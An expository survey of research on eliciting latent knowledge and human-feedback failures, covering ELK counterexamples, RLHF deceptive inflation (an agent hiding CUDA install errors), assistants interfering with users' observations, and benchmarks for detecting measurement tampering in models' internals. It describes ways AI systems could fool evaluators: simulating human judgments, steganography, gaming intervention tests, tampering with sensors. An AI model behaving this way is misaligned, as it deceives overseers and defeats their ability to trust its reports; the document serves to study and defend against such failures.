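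Labelling errors make training more likely to produce the human simulator. If a trick fools the people labelling 5 episodes out of 10,000, the direct translator disagrees with five labels and the human simulator with none. Christiano and colleagues think there are good ways to reduce such errors, such as using only answers that people are very sure of and having an AI point out how those answers might be wrong. If training needs only 10,000 labels, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should be tolerable. They worry more that training could produce the human simulator even when every label is correct.

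### Better-informed labels

In one remedy, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool colleagues who are watching, and then labels the episode. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives an answer that doesn't match the operator's label.

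But a reporter could instead simulate an observer who checks all hundred flaws. It would match every label and still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the same problem would recur. Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which adjusts their parameters step by step to reduce the loss. This training may discover useful facts using fewer resources than any research process needs to explain them. The reporter could then simulate the best-informed people that the budget allows, and fail on whatever they still don't understand.

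A similar objection applies to adding sensors. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers cameras that the predictor is not trained to forecast but whose footage people see before labelling. A human simulator can work out where those cameras probably are, predict what they will show, and answer as a person would after seeing all of it. Another proposal has an AI design an experiment that would expose a fake diamond. The experiment fails if the tampering also affects the instruments that record the result, as Ring and Orseau's delusion box would. The AI might also design an experiment that does the tampering, which would make a room that had not been tampered with look suspicious.

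### Penalties and their counterexamples

If the labels can't separate the two reporters, perhaps their structure can. Engineers can train the reporter $r$ to minimise

$$L(r) + \lambda\,\Omega(r),$$

where $L$ is the loss on the labelled questions, $\Omega$ is a penalty on some feature of the reporter, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. When the two reporters have the same $L$, training should prefer the one with the smaller penalty. A counterexample is a possible predictor for which the human simulator has the smaller one.

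A penalty on complexity may not favour the direct translator, even though the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason and the direct translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts. The dictionary can be longer than the model, as Christiano and colleagues show with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules about their neighbours. The predictor represents every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or collide. To find an object in the predictor's state, the direct translator must store its exact pattern of cells. The human simulator needs only rules such as "moves diagonally at speed 1". If each object has a million cells, the patterns may take far more space to write down than the rules.

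Penalizing computing time is more promising. The predictor has already inferred what happened, so the direct translator can look up the result, while the human simulator has to work backwards from the footage. A refinement penalizes the reporter according to how much of the predictor's computation it must wait for. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a thief takes the diamond, but the human simulator must wait for the finished footage, in case the picture in front of the camera later rips and reveals the theft.

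In the counterexample, a robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the predictor may not yet have computed whether the theft happens. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as either the diamond is certain to be safe or people are certain to think it is can finish before the direct translator. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty favors it.

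When *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited outsiders to suggest better training strategies, the Alignment Research Center could describe a failure for every strategy it had thought of. *ELK prize results* reports that people submitted 197 proposals. The Center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal earned a prize if it overcame all the counterexamples already published. The Center then described a new counterexample to each of the main prizewinning ideas, so none of them solved the problem in the worst case.

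Several proposals that received honourable mentions rewarded reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening. Take two situations with identical footage, one with a diamond and one with a picture of a diamond. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, while the direct translator gives different ones. However, a reporter can vary its answers without tracking the truth, by using the predictor's internal state $z$ as a random seed. Suppose a person who saw the footage would be 99% sure that the diamond is there. The reporter uses $z$ to generate a pseudorandom number from 1 to 100, and answers "no" if the number is 1. Its answers depend on the internal state and are plausible given the footage, but they have nothing to do with whether the diamond was stolen.

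A stronger version rewards answers that help a second AI, for example by letting it reconstruct the predictor's internal state. Random answers would be hard for this AI to use, but the reporter could hide information in its choice of words (steganography). Restricting the reporter to short, mutually consistent answers prevents this, but it could still encode messages in its answers about details that the footage leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Questions about the Moon are easy to exclude, but the footage also leaves open whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The Center gave prizes to proposals that only this second kind of steganography could defeat.

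Abram Demski proposed testing the reporter's answers by intervention. Engineers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that turns the answer to one question from "yes" to "no", rerun the later stages of the predictor, and check whether the reporter's other answers change sensibly. For the direct translator, removing the diamond should also change the answers about what a visitor would find. But a bad reporter could use a small, fixed part of the state as a signal. If that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a person who has seen the footage. If it has been altered, the reporter interprets the alteration as a description of a hypothetical situation and simulates a person answering questions about that situation. Altering the signal is then the smallest change that flips the answer, so the test makes that change and the reporter passes.

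These counterexamples describe what could happen and aren't evidence that a real network would produce such a reporter. Some also need fairly pessimistic assumptions about the predictor. Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties and data if they had to use a powerful system tomorrow. They would then distrust any plan that even one reporter flagged. This helps only if at least one reporter answers honestly about the trick the plan uses.

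In 2021, researchers at the Alignment Research Center were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. The direct translator's answers should be consistent because the predictor represents a consistent world, whereas the human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that fits the footage. The researchers could not yet define a "reason" precisely enough to use it in training. The center later described a related mathematical problem, formalising the presumption of independence, as central to its approach to ELK. The presumption is that quantities are unrelated until an argument connects them.

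### The no-free-lunch theorem and the reporter

The human simulator resembles the mirror-image environment in the no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt reward. In both cases, two hypotheses agree on all the available data but disagree about something important. However, there are two reasons why the theorem does not imply that eliciting latent knowledge is impossible.

The agent in a corrupt reward MDP receives the same inputs in the two environments, but a reporter receives the predictor's internal state, which may well differ depending on whether the camera is filming the diamond or a picture of it, even when the footage is identical.

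The theorem also relies on each explanation being correct in some environment, so that an agent with a built-in preference for one does badly wherever the other is true. The engineers, however, always want the direct translator over the human simulator, so a training method that reliably preferred direct translators would always be right. Nobody knows how to express that preference in terms that training can use.

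For the mirror-image proof to apply as it stands, there would have to be two possible cases in which the predictor has the same parameters and internal states, people give the same labels, and the correct answer to some unlabelled yes-or-no question is reversed. Any training method would then produce the same reporter in both. If its probability of error is $\varepsilon$ in one case and $\varepsilon'$ in the other, then

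$$\varepsilon + \varepsilon' = 1,$$

so in one of them the reporter is wrong at least half the time.

But the correct answer here is whatever the predictor represents as true, so the same computation would have to represent a real diamond in one case and a picture in the other. That is easy to arrange for two unlabelled numbers, but harder when a predictor uses them to forecast, because a picture, unlike a diamond, might later rip. A proof would have to find a symmetry in the predictor that swaps the two representations while leaving every forecast and every labelled case unchanged. Such a symmetry exists for a glass copy that no sensor will ever expose, but then the predictor has no knowledge that the diamond was replaced, so a reporter has none to elicit.

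A different proof could target the training preferences by showing that for every practical training method, there is some predictor and some set of human labels for which the method fails to produce a direct translator. Paul Christiano and colleagues take one method at a time and look for a predictor that makes it fail. Even if they found one for every method they tried, an untried method might still work. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

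### The problem as a causal influence diagram

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, restate the problem with the diagrams that Everitt, one of the paper's five authors, had used to study tampering. One of their examples is an agent that judges whether computer code is correct. Let $Y$ be whether the code really is correct, $D$ the agent's answer, and $E$ the verdict of a human engineer who has also read the code. The agent's reward is

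$$U(D,E) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } D=E,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When the engineer can't directly check whether the code is correct, no arrow leads from $Y$ to the engineer's verdict or to the reward, so the code's correctness can affect the reward only through what the engineer can observe.

Their main definitions are as follows:

- A variable is *observable* for someone making a decision if an arrow leads from it to that decision, and *latent* otherwise. The latent knowledge in ELK is knowledge about variables that are latent for the people asking.
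- An agent is *robustly capable* if it has an optimal policy for every change in how the variables are distributed, such as a switch from ordinary code to code written to mislead.
- An answer is *truthful* if it matches the actual value of $Y$.
- An answer is *honest* if it is the most probable value of $Y$ according to the agent's own model of the world, given what the agent observes.
- A *training strategy* consists of a reward computed from what the developers observe, a way of collecting training data, and an algorithm that turns the data into a trained agent.

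A strategy solves ELK if it produces a question-answering agent that is both robustly capable and honest. An honest answer can still be false. For example, a football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will honestly make the wrong call when they are mistaken.

The paper's positive result is that honest and truthful policies coincide if reading the code carefully enough settles whether it is correct and the agent is close enough to optimal. Friedl and colleagues use an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Everitt about agents that fall short of the best possible reward by less than $\delta$ under every relevant shift. The probabilities in such an agent's causal model of the world are off by at most an amount proportional to $\delta$. The correct verdict has probability 1 given the code, so the agent gives it a probability of at least $1-c\,\delta$ for some constant $c$. When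 $c\,\delta$ is below one half, the correct verdict is the agent's best guess, and honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. Developers who could always check the answers could therefore reward honesty by rewarding truthful answers.

The first negative result applies when the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, such as always approving code with a certain timing error. An agent that recognises the error earns 1 for approving the code and 0 for calling it faulty, so the optimal policy is to approve it. Friedl and colleagues conclude that every robustly capable agent becomes an *evaluation simulator*, which gives the answer the evaluator would give. A human simulator is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a person. Random mistakes don't have this effect as long as the truth remains the best guess about the evaluator's verdict.

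The second result, which gives the paper its title, is that correct feedback during training doesn't guarantee honesty afterwards. It concerns an engineer who judges every piece of training code correctly but would miss a subtle bug elsewhere. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator then both earn the full reward in training. They differ on code with the subtle bug, which the honest agent calls faulty and the simulator calls correct. If the training strategy doesn't favor any of the agents that are optimal in training over the others, it may produce the simulator.

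The proof uses a more general lemma about two objectives that share optimal policies throughout training but lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. An indifferent strategy may produce an agent that pursues the wrong objective with full competence, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Unlike the no-free-lunch theorem, the lemma gives no lower bound on how often this happens.

### How much the indifference assumption does

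A strategy counts as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Once the proof has shown that the evaluation simulator is optimal in training, it follows almost immediately that the strategy may produce the simulator. The theorem gives no probability for this outcome, so it applies equally to a strategy that produces the simulator half the time and to one that produces it once in a million runs, provided the developers cannot rule that outcome out.

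The theorem therefore rules out relying on reward alone. Christiano and colleagues had already reached this conclusion informally in 2021, and it led them to look for penalties. The theorem would not apply to a method with a penalty that provably favoured honest agents, because such a method would not be indifferent. It also would not apply to plain gradient descent if someone proved that gradient descent always favours the direct translator. The paper's title therefore overstates the result. In terms of the no-free-lunch comparison, Friedl and colleagues prove that the data are ambiguous but assume that training has no useful bias, which a general impossibility theorem would also have to prove.

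The result about predictable mistakes is the more informative of the two because it does not require indifference. Its weak point is the step from a false answer to a dishonest one. The theory guarantees an accurate model only for an agent that performs well under every shift, including shifts that never occur in training. An agent that has only learned to match the engineer on the training code might believe that code with the timing error is correct, in which case its approval would be false but honest.

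The positive result holds for almost all environments in which the best policy changes when the environment changes, and in which the agent's answer affects its reward directly, without first changing something else. A reporter that learns from recorded episodes can meet the second condition, but one that learns while its answers control the vault cannot. The result shows that a capable agent has an accurate model, but not how to find that model inside a network. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) proposes to identify when algorithms can recover an agent's causal knowledge.

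Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the real environment, and that people and the agent mean the same thing by each question. These assumptions make the negative results stronger, since honesty is hard to guarantee even without a translation problem. But they leave out ontology identification, the focus of most of Christiano and colleagues' report. If the predictor has no single variable for the diamond, only a record of what is at each point in space, the definition of an honest answer does not yet apply to it.

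The definition also has the reporter give a best guess instead of a probability. A reporter that is 51% sure the diamond will be on its pedestal is therefore honest if it answers "yes". The vault's owner would want to know about the 49% chance that it won't be there, and belief-based reward would take that chance into account.

In the formal model, the evaluator has a correct model of the world and makes the best possible guess from what it observes. Friedl and colleagues call this assumption overly optimistic. Someone watching footage of the vault may misjudge how likely it is that a picture is hiding the pedestal.

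## When the human evaluator sees only the observations

If engineers knew how a person misjudges footage, they might be able to correct for it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this idea for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. In RLHF, people compare pairs of examples of a model's behaviour, a second model learns a reward that explains their choices, and the first model is then trained to increase that reward.

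Let $G(s)$ be the return of a sequence of states $s$, meaning the total true reward along it. The usual theory assumes that a person who sees everything prefers $s$ to $s'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(G(s)-G(s'))\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Under this *Boltzmann-rational* model, people err most when two options are close in value, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer errors. Enough comparisons reveal every difference in return and so determine $G$ up to an added constant, which does not change which policy is best.

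Now suppose that the person sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file. Let $B(s'\mid o)$ be the probability they give to the sequence $s'$ after seeing $o$. They compare the returns they expect, and standard RLHF, which assumes that they saw everything, learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid O(s))\,G(s').$$

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected true return of a policy $\pi$, and let $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ be its expected $G_{\text{obs}}$, which is how good the policy looks. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF selects the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$.

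### Hiding failures and paying to impress

The overestimation error of a sequence is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Let $E^+(\pi)$ and $E^-(\pi)$ be the averages of these errors under a policy. Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to a reference policy, here a truly optimal policy $\pi^*$:

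- *Deceptive inflation*: $E^+$ is higher and the policy looks better.
- *Overjustification*: $E^-$ is lower and the true return is lower.

Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail. The supervisor is better informed, but the two have no time left to discuss what to do next.

Suppose that $\pi$ looks as good as any policy can but isn't truly optimal, while $\pi^*$ is truly optimal but doesn't look as good as $\pi$. The theorem is that $\pi$ must show at least one of the two failures. For every sequence, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals $G_{\text{obs}}-G$, so on average

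$$E^+(\pi)-E^-(\pi)=J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi).$$

Since $\pi$ looks better than $\pi^*$ and is worse,

$$\big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)\big]+\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\big]>0.$$

Substituting the first equation for both policies and rearranging gives

$$\big[E^+(\pi)-E^+(\pi^*)\big]+\big[E^-(\pi^*)-E^-(\pi)\big]>0.$$

At least one bracket must be positive. If the first is positive, $\pi$ shows deceptive inflation, and if the second is positive, it shows overjustification. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation. The result classifies the ways RLHF can go wrong but doesn't predict how often it will.

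In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers, for a reward of 1, and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on graphics chips. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure subtracts 6 because the user dislikes concealment. A log that mentions only the drivers could mean that the agent stopped there or that it hid a failure. The table gives values for a trusting user, who thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely after seeing such a log, and a suspicious user, who thinks it is 90% likely. The CUDA installation succeeds 50% of the time in the trusting case and 10% of the time in the suspicious case.

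| Plan | Trusting user: true value | Trusting user: apparent value | Suspicious user: true value | Suspicious user: apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the trusting user, RLHF selects the plan that hides errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. With the suspicious user, the best plan is to stop, but stopping looks to the user like a cover-up. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail and leaves any error visible, which is called overjustification. Hiding an error looks better than showing it whenever the user's suspicion is below 5/6. In simulations with an artificial user and an even chance of success, the trained agent switched plans exactly at the predicted threshold.

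People can't always solve the problem by changing how they answer. In the vault, hanging a picture scores higher than guarding if the owner prefers footage of a diamond, because guarding sometimes fails, and letting the thief take the diamond openly scores highest if the owner prefers footage of an empty pedestal. No preference between the two kinds of footage makes guarding score higher than both alternatives. Lang and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure, in which standard RLHF doesn't prefer the best action however people compare the observations.

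### What comparisons can reveal

A learning system that knew the person's beliefs could look for returns that explain the comparisons given those beliefs. Treat $G$ as a list with one number for each sequence, and $B$ as a matrix with one row for each observation. The comparisons depend on $G$ only through the product $BG$, so another return function $\tilde G$ explains them equally well exactly when

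$$\tilde G = G+G'+c,\qquad BG'=0,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is itself a sum of rewards for individual states. The condition $BG'=0$ means that the changes cancel out in every belief the person might form. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such $G'$ the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the comparisons determine the true return up to a constant.

In the CUDA example, the user's comparisons still leave the return function ambiguous. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the user thinks both are equally likely, adding 100 to the return for success with suppression and subtracting 100 from the return for success without it doesn't change the user's comparisons, because the two changes cancel in the expected return. A system that knows the user's beliefs perfectly could therefore still conclude that suppressing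 errors is valuable.

In another example, an agent installs the programming language Python and then perhaps NumPy, a library for numerical work. NumPy installs silently, so a log that shows only Python could mean that the agent stopped there or that it also installed NumPy. Comparisons involving this log reveal only an average of the two returns. But each return is a sum of rewards for states, and the logs for doing nothing, failing at once and failing after installing Python are unambiguous. The returns for these three outcomes determine the return for stopping after Python, and the average then gives the return for also installing NumPy.

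Standard RLHF did not find the best policy in any of four simulated settings of these examples. A version that used the correct beliefs found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck because ambiguity remained. In the fourth, this version still hid errors.

When there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred return, though the factor may be large. If there is ambiguity, however, even a correct model of the person's beliefs can lead to a worse policy than the one standard RLHF selects. Lang and colleagues construct a case where this happens for some of the returns that fit every comparison.

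### Beliefs about features

Nobody watching a vault assigns a probability to every possible sequence of physical states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program contains a security flaw. Let $\lambda_i(s)$ be the extent to which feature $i$ is present in a sequence, and $\epsilon_i(o)$ the extent to which the person believes it is present after seeing $o$. If the person gives feature $i$ a value of $w_i$, then the true return and the person's rating are

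$$G(s)=\sum_i\lambda_i(s)\,w_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad G_{\mathcal O}(o)=\sum_i\epsilon_i(o)\,w_i.$$

The values $w_i$ are the same in both. Given the evaluator's beliefs, a system can infer these values from the ratings, then apply them to what really happened. If the evaluator praises a robot hand that hovers in front of an object, the system attributes the praise to grasping, because the evaluator thought the hand was grasping the object.

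Suppose a reviewer gives a working program a rating of 1 without noticing its security flaw. If the reviewer never notices a flaw in any program, the ratings are consistent with any value for security flaws, including a large positive one. But suppose the reviewer also sees a second program, the same in every relevant respect, notices its flaw, and rates it −9. As far as the reviewer knows, the programs differ only in the flaw, so a flaw must be worth −10. The first program has a flaw too, so the system can correct its return to −9. It can do this only if its model includes both the flaw and the fact that the reviewer missed it.

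More generally, the ratings determine the true return if the true features of every sequence are a weighted sum of features that the person sometimes believes are present. People have to recognise some instances of each type of problem, but not all of them.

Prior knowledge about the evaluator's values can make up for missing observations. In one example, an evaluator watches a hand press a button on a two-by-two grid but can't see depth. An arrangement and its mirror image look the same, so the ratings are compatible with a reward that favours pressing the button in one and penalises it in the other. This ambiguity disappears if the system is told that the evaluator doesn't care which way round the scene is.

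Nobody has an exact list of a person's features either. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model is enough if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and ratings that the exact model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity. Broadening the model makes the first requirement easier to meet but can make the second harder, because a broader model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the exact one.

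They suggest building such a model from a large pretrained network. The network's internal state while processing what really happened would stand in for $\lambda$. A second version, adapted to share the evaluator's blind spots, would process what the evaluator saw, and its internal state would stand in for $\epsilon$. Engineers would fit a linear reward on the second version's internal state to predict the ratings, then apply the same weights to the first version's. Nobody would have to label any features, as long as there exists a single linear map that converts both versions' internal states into the evaluator's features.

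The second version is in effect a human simulator, which does no harm here because it is used to explain ratings, not to score plans. But the person's mistakes have to be present in its internal state as well as in its answers. The suggested ways to achieve this are prompting the network to think like a typical evaluator, training it further, or using an earlier, less capable copy. A prompted network might give a person's answers while its internal state still represents the flaw that the person missed. The reward would then be fitted as if the person had seen the flaw and approved it. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal and did not test it.

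### Assistants that withhold information

An RLHF agent hides errors because its objective is to look good. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) asks whether an assistant that shares the person's goal would ever reduce what the person sees. Its model extends CIRL so that the person and the assistant may each see things the other doesn't.

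An action *interferes* with observations if some other action has the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but gives the person a more informative observation. Let $P(o\mid s)$ be the chance of observation $o$ in state $s$ under the alternative action, and $\hat P(\hat o\mid s)$ the chance of observation $\hat o$ under the action in question. The alternative is at least as informative if a fixed, possibly random rule $F$ can convert its observations into the others without access to the state:

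$$\hat P(\hat o\mid s)=\sum_o F(\hat o\mid o)\,P(o\mid s)\quad\text{for every } s.$$

It is strictly more informative if no rule works in the other direction. For example, anyone with a full log can delete its error messages, but nobody can reconstruct them from the shortened log. Whether an action counts as interference depends on what the modeller includes in the state. A picture that stays in front of the vault's camera changes the state, so hanging it counts as interference only if the modeller treats it purely as a change to what the owner sees.

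Sometimes an assistant with the right goal does the opposite of the RLHF agent. Suppose it is about to install CUDA on a machine with logging switched off, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if CUDA is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the user doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, the user runs it only if the installation succeeded and gets 0.5 on average, so the optimal assistant switches logging on.

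Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant has no private information, some optimal pair of policies for the person and the assistant involves no interfering actions. They take any optimal pair and replace each interfering action with the more informative one. The person can apply the rule $F$ to each new observation and act as before, so the pair loses nothing. The same result holds if the assistant has private information but can send the person unlimited free messages. In practice, messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. The theorem also guarantees only that some optimal assistant does not interfere, so other optimal assistants may still do so.

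### Why an assistant with the right goal might interfere

Suppose a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions. The assistant knows which ones are compatible with the user's other software but can only delete entries from the list. It deletes the incompatible ones, and the user picks any version that remains. Every optimal pair of policies in this game requires such deletions.

Each deletion on its own destroys information, but a user who knows the assistant's rule can tell from the shortened list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition of interference, which compares whole policies instead of single actions. Under this definition, every game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant does not interfere. It also covers omissions. An assistant that knows a door is locked can interfere by not trying the handle, because a visible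 attempt would have shown the person that it was locked.

An assistant may also interfere with what a person sees in order to learn what they want. Suppose a user must choose between two computers with ordinary processors, made by different manufacturers. Getting the preferred manufacturer is worth 1. Later, the assistant will choose between a graphics-based computer and an ordinary one for the user, which is worth 10 if it picks the type the user prefers. The assistant can make one of the first two computers look graphics-based. If every preference is equally likely, showing the truth earns 1 now and an average of 5 later. The false display leads the user to choose by type instead of manufacturer, which earns an average of 0.5 now, but that choice reveals the more important preference, so the assistant earns 10 later.

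The user could instead signal this preference through an agreed code, choosing the first computer to mean "graphics-based" and the second to mean "ordinary". That would require an unnatural convention and a willingness to accept the computer the user likes less. If the user and the assistant can send each other messages, the false display is no longer needed.

Human error provides another reason. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies the better setting but not how much better it is. A Boltzmann-rational user with $\beta=1$ picks the wrong setting 27% of the time when the difference is 1, but only 0.1% of the time when it is 7. With the summary, the expected difference is always 4 and the error rate is 1.8%. The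 average rewards are

$$\text{manual: }\ \frac12\cdot\frac{7e^7}{e^7+1}+\frac12\cdot\frac{e}{e+1}\approx 3.86,\qquad \text{summary: }\ \frac{4e^4}{e^4+1}\approx 3.93.$$

The assistant therefore does slightly better by showing the summary, because the summary stops the user from being careless when little is at stake. The formula doesn't include the manual's length, so the result doesn't depend on people misreading long manuals. Whether real people behave like this user is an empirical question, which the example doesn't answer.

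Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice between five products. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers. The person saw the first number for every product, while the assistant saw the second for some products and could hide products from the person. When the assistant had no private information, each additional hidden product lowered the average reward. When it had more private information, hiding more products raised the average reward. When the person chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five products, which left the person only one to choose. An assistant that underestimated a person's competence would have the same reason to make the choice for them.

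### When less information does harm

The amount of information a person receives is a poor test for harmful tampering. Suppressing a CUDA error and deleting an incompatible CUDA version both remove lines from a user's screen, but suppressing the error lowers the true reward, while deleting the incompatible version raises it. Overjustification also lowers the true reward, even though it gives the user more information.

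It matters more whether the person knows what the assistant is doing. Emmons and colleagues show that someone who knows the assistant's policy and how the environment works can form calibrated beliefs even when the assistant interferes. They are less certain than they could be, but not systematically wrong. Lang and colleagues show similarly that in RLHF, $J_{\text{obs}}=J$ if the evaluator knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly. For example, someone who knows that an agent always suppresses errors will take silence after an attempted installation as a sign of failure.

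Real evaluators rarely have this knowledge, and a shared goal doesn't guarantee that they will be told the truth. The user who believes the false entry for a graphics-based computer is misled, even though the assistant is acting in the user's interest. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition of tampering, a designer could count filtered lists as within the display's intended range and invented entries as outside it. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

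### Corruption that follows from a person's beliefs

In a corrupt reward MDP, the corruption function can give each corrupt state any observed reward. When the corruption comes from a person's inference, it must follow the formula for $G_{\text{obs}}$. Two sequences that look the same get the same observed return. That return is an average of the true returns of the sequences the person considers possible, so it can't be higher than the highest of these or lower than the lowest.

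If the person's beliefs are known, this structure also rules out the argument behind the no-free-lunch theorem. That argument works by reversing every true reward and choosing a new corruption function that leaves the data unchanged. With fixed beliefs, reversing every true return turns $BG$ into $-BG$, which reverses the person's preferences and so changes the data. If the beliefs are unknown, different values combined with different beliefs can still produce the same answers.

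Such a model can also describe errors that depend on the action being judged, which decoupled approval cannot remove. Suppose the vault's owner thinks that clear footage of a diamond is genuine 95% of the time. The rating for such footage is then

$$0.95\,G(\text{diamond})+0.05\,G(\text{picture}).$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. The engineers get a second equation when the owner rates an episode in which a thief clumsily hangs a picture in full view, and they can then solve for both values. They learn that a picture is worth nothing, even though the owner rates footage of a well-hung one highly. But to score a new plan, they still need to know whether its forecast footage would show the diamond or a picture, and that information may exist only in the predictor's internal state.

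## Experiments on detecting tampered measurements from a model's internals

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, looked for signs of tampering inside real, though fairly small, language models. They trained each model to predict several measurements of an outcome, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault. In some cases every measurement is positive although the outcome did not occur. The task is to identify those cases from the model's internal state, without labelled examples of them.

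### Real and fake positives

In the simplest of the four datasets, the vault is a list in a short Python program. The list starts with a diamond in it. A protector and a robber then each run code that can change the list or other parts of the program. Afterward, three measurements check whether the shiniest item shines like a diamond, whether the hardest item is as hard as one, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". A simple theft makes all three negative. In one example of tampering, the robber takes the diamond but all three stay positive, because the protector has put in an equally hard rock and rewritten the code behind the other two measurements.

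When all the measurements are positive, the case is a *real positive* if the outcome occurred and a *fake positive* if it did not. The training data consist of trusted and untrusted cases. Trusted cases contain only simple actions, which never produce a fake positive. Untrusted cases also contain more complicated actions, and the training process gets no information about which of them involve tampering. Of the 20,000 untrusted vault programs, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, and 15% have conflicting measurements.

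The other datasets have a similar structure.

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | How all of them can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still in the list | Shine, hardness, printed description | Decoys and rewritten code |
| Generated stories | An AI earns a set profit | An auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and examines transactions | The AI fakes all three sources |
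| Text properties | A text meets the last condition on a list | Three features that a rewriter adds if the condition holds | Other conditions add similar features |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | Test cases | The tests miss the error |

Roger and colleagues score a method by how often it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P\big(\text{score}(x_{\text{real}})>\text{score}(x_{\text{fake}})\big).$$

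Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

None of the four datasets tests a method on cases the researchers couldn't label, because they had the correct labels and withheld them from training. Anyone can check whether the diamond is in the list by running the program. The stories stop before the AI carries out its plan, so OpenAI's GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the answers treated as correct. A high score on the stories therefore means agreeing with GPT-4 about fictional events.

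### Finding the outcome without labels

Most of the methods train a *probe*, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state and is about the simplest reporter possible. As an upper bound, Roger and colleagues trained a probe on the correct labels. As baselines, they trained a model on the trusted cases alone, or used the model's own confidence that all the measurements would be positive. The first baseline has the same weakness as training a reporter on easy episodes, because in the trusted cases "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements are positive" are always both true or both false.

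Four other methods try to separate the two:

- *Probing for evidence of tampering* trains a probe to distinguish trusted cases from untrusted cases with conflicting measurements. A conflict suggests that tampering partly failed, and the hope is that the probe will also react to tampering that fully succeeded.
- *Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives look stranger than real ones.
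- *Probing after concept erasure* first removes the direction in the internal state that separates all-positive cases from the rest. A probe trained on the trusted cases then has to use something else.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning* trains the model further to predict whether all the measurements are positive, but leaves out the untrusted cases in which they are. The model then has no reason to connect signs of successful tampering to that prediction.

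All four methods beat the baselines on the diamond dataset. With a model of 350 million parameters, the evidence probe scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. On the generated stories, the evidence probe again did best but fell well short of the near-perfect ceiling. That ceiling shows that the internal state contained the information in a form a simple probe could use, but the methods lacked a way to find it without labels. One baseline scored below 0.5 on these stories, so what it had learned from the trusted ones was misleading on the untrusted ones.

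The evidence probe also beat the baselines on text properties but did not come close to the ceiling. On function correctness, no method beat the simplest baselines. The model for that dataset may have had little knowledge to elicit, since it was poor at predicting individual test results, with an AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.97 on the diamond dataset.

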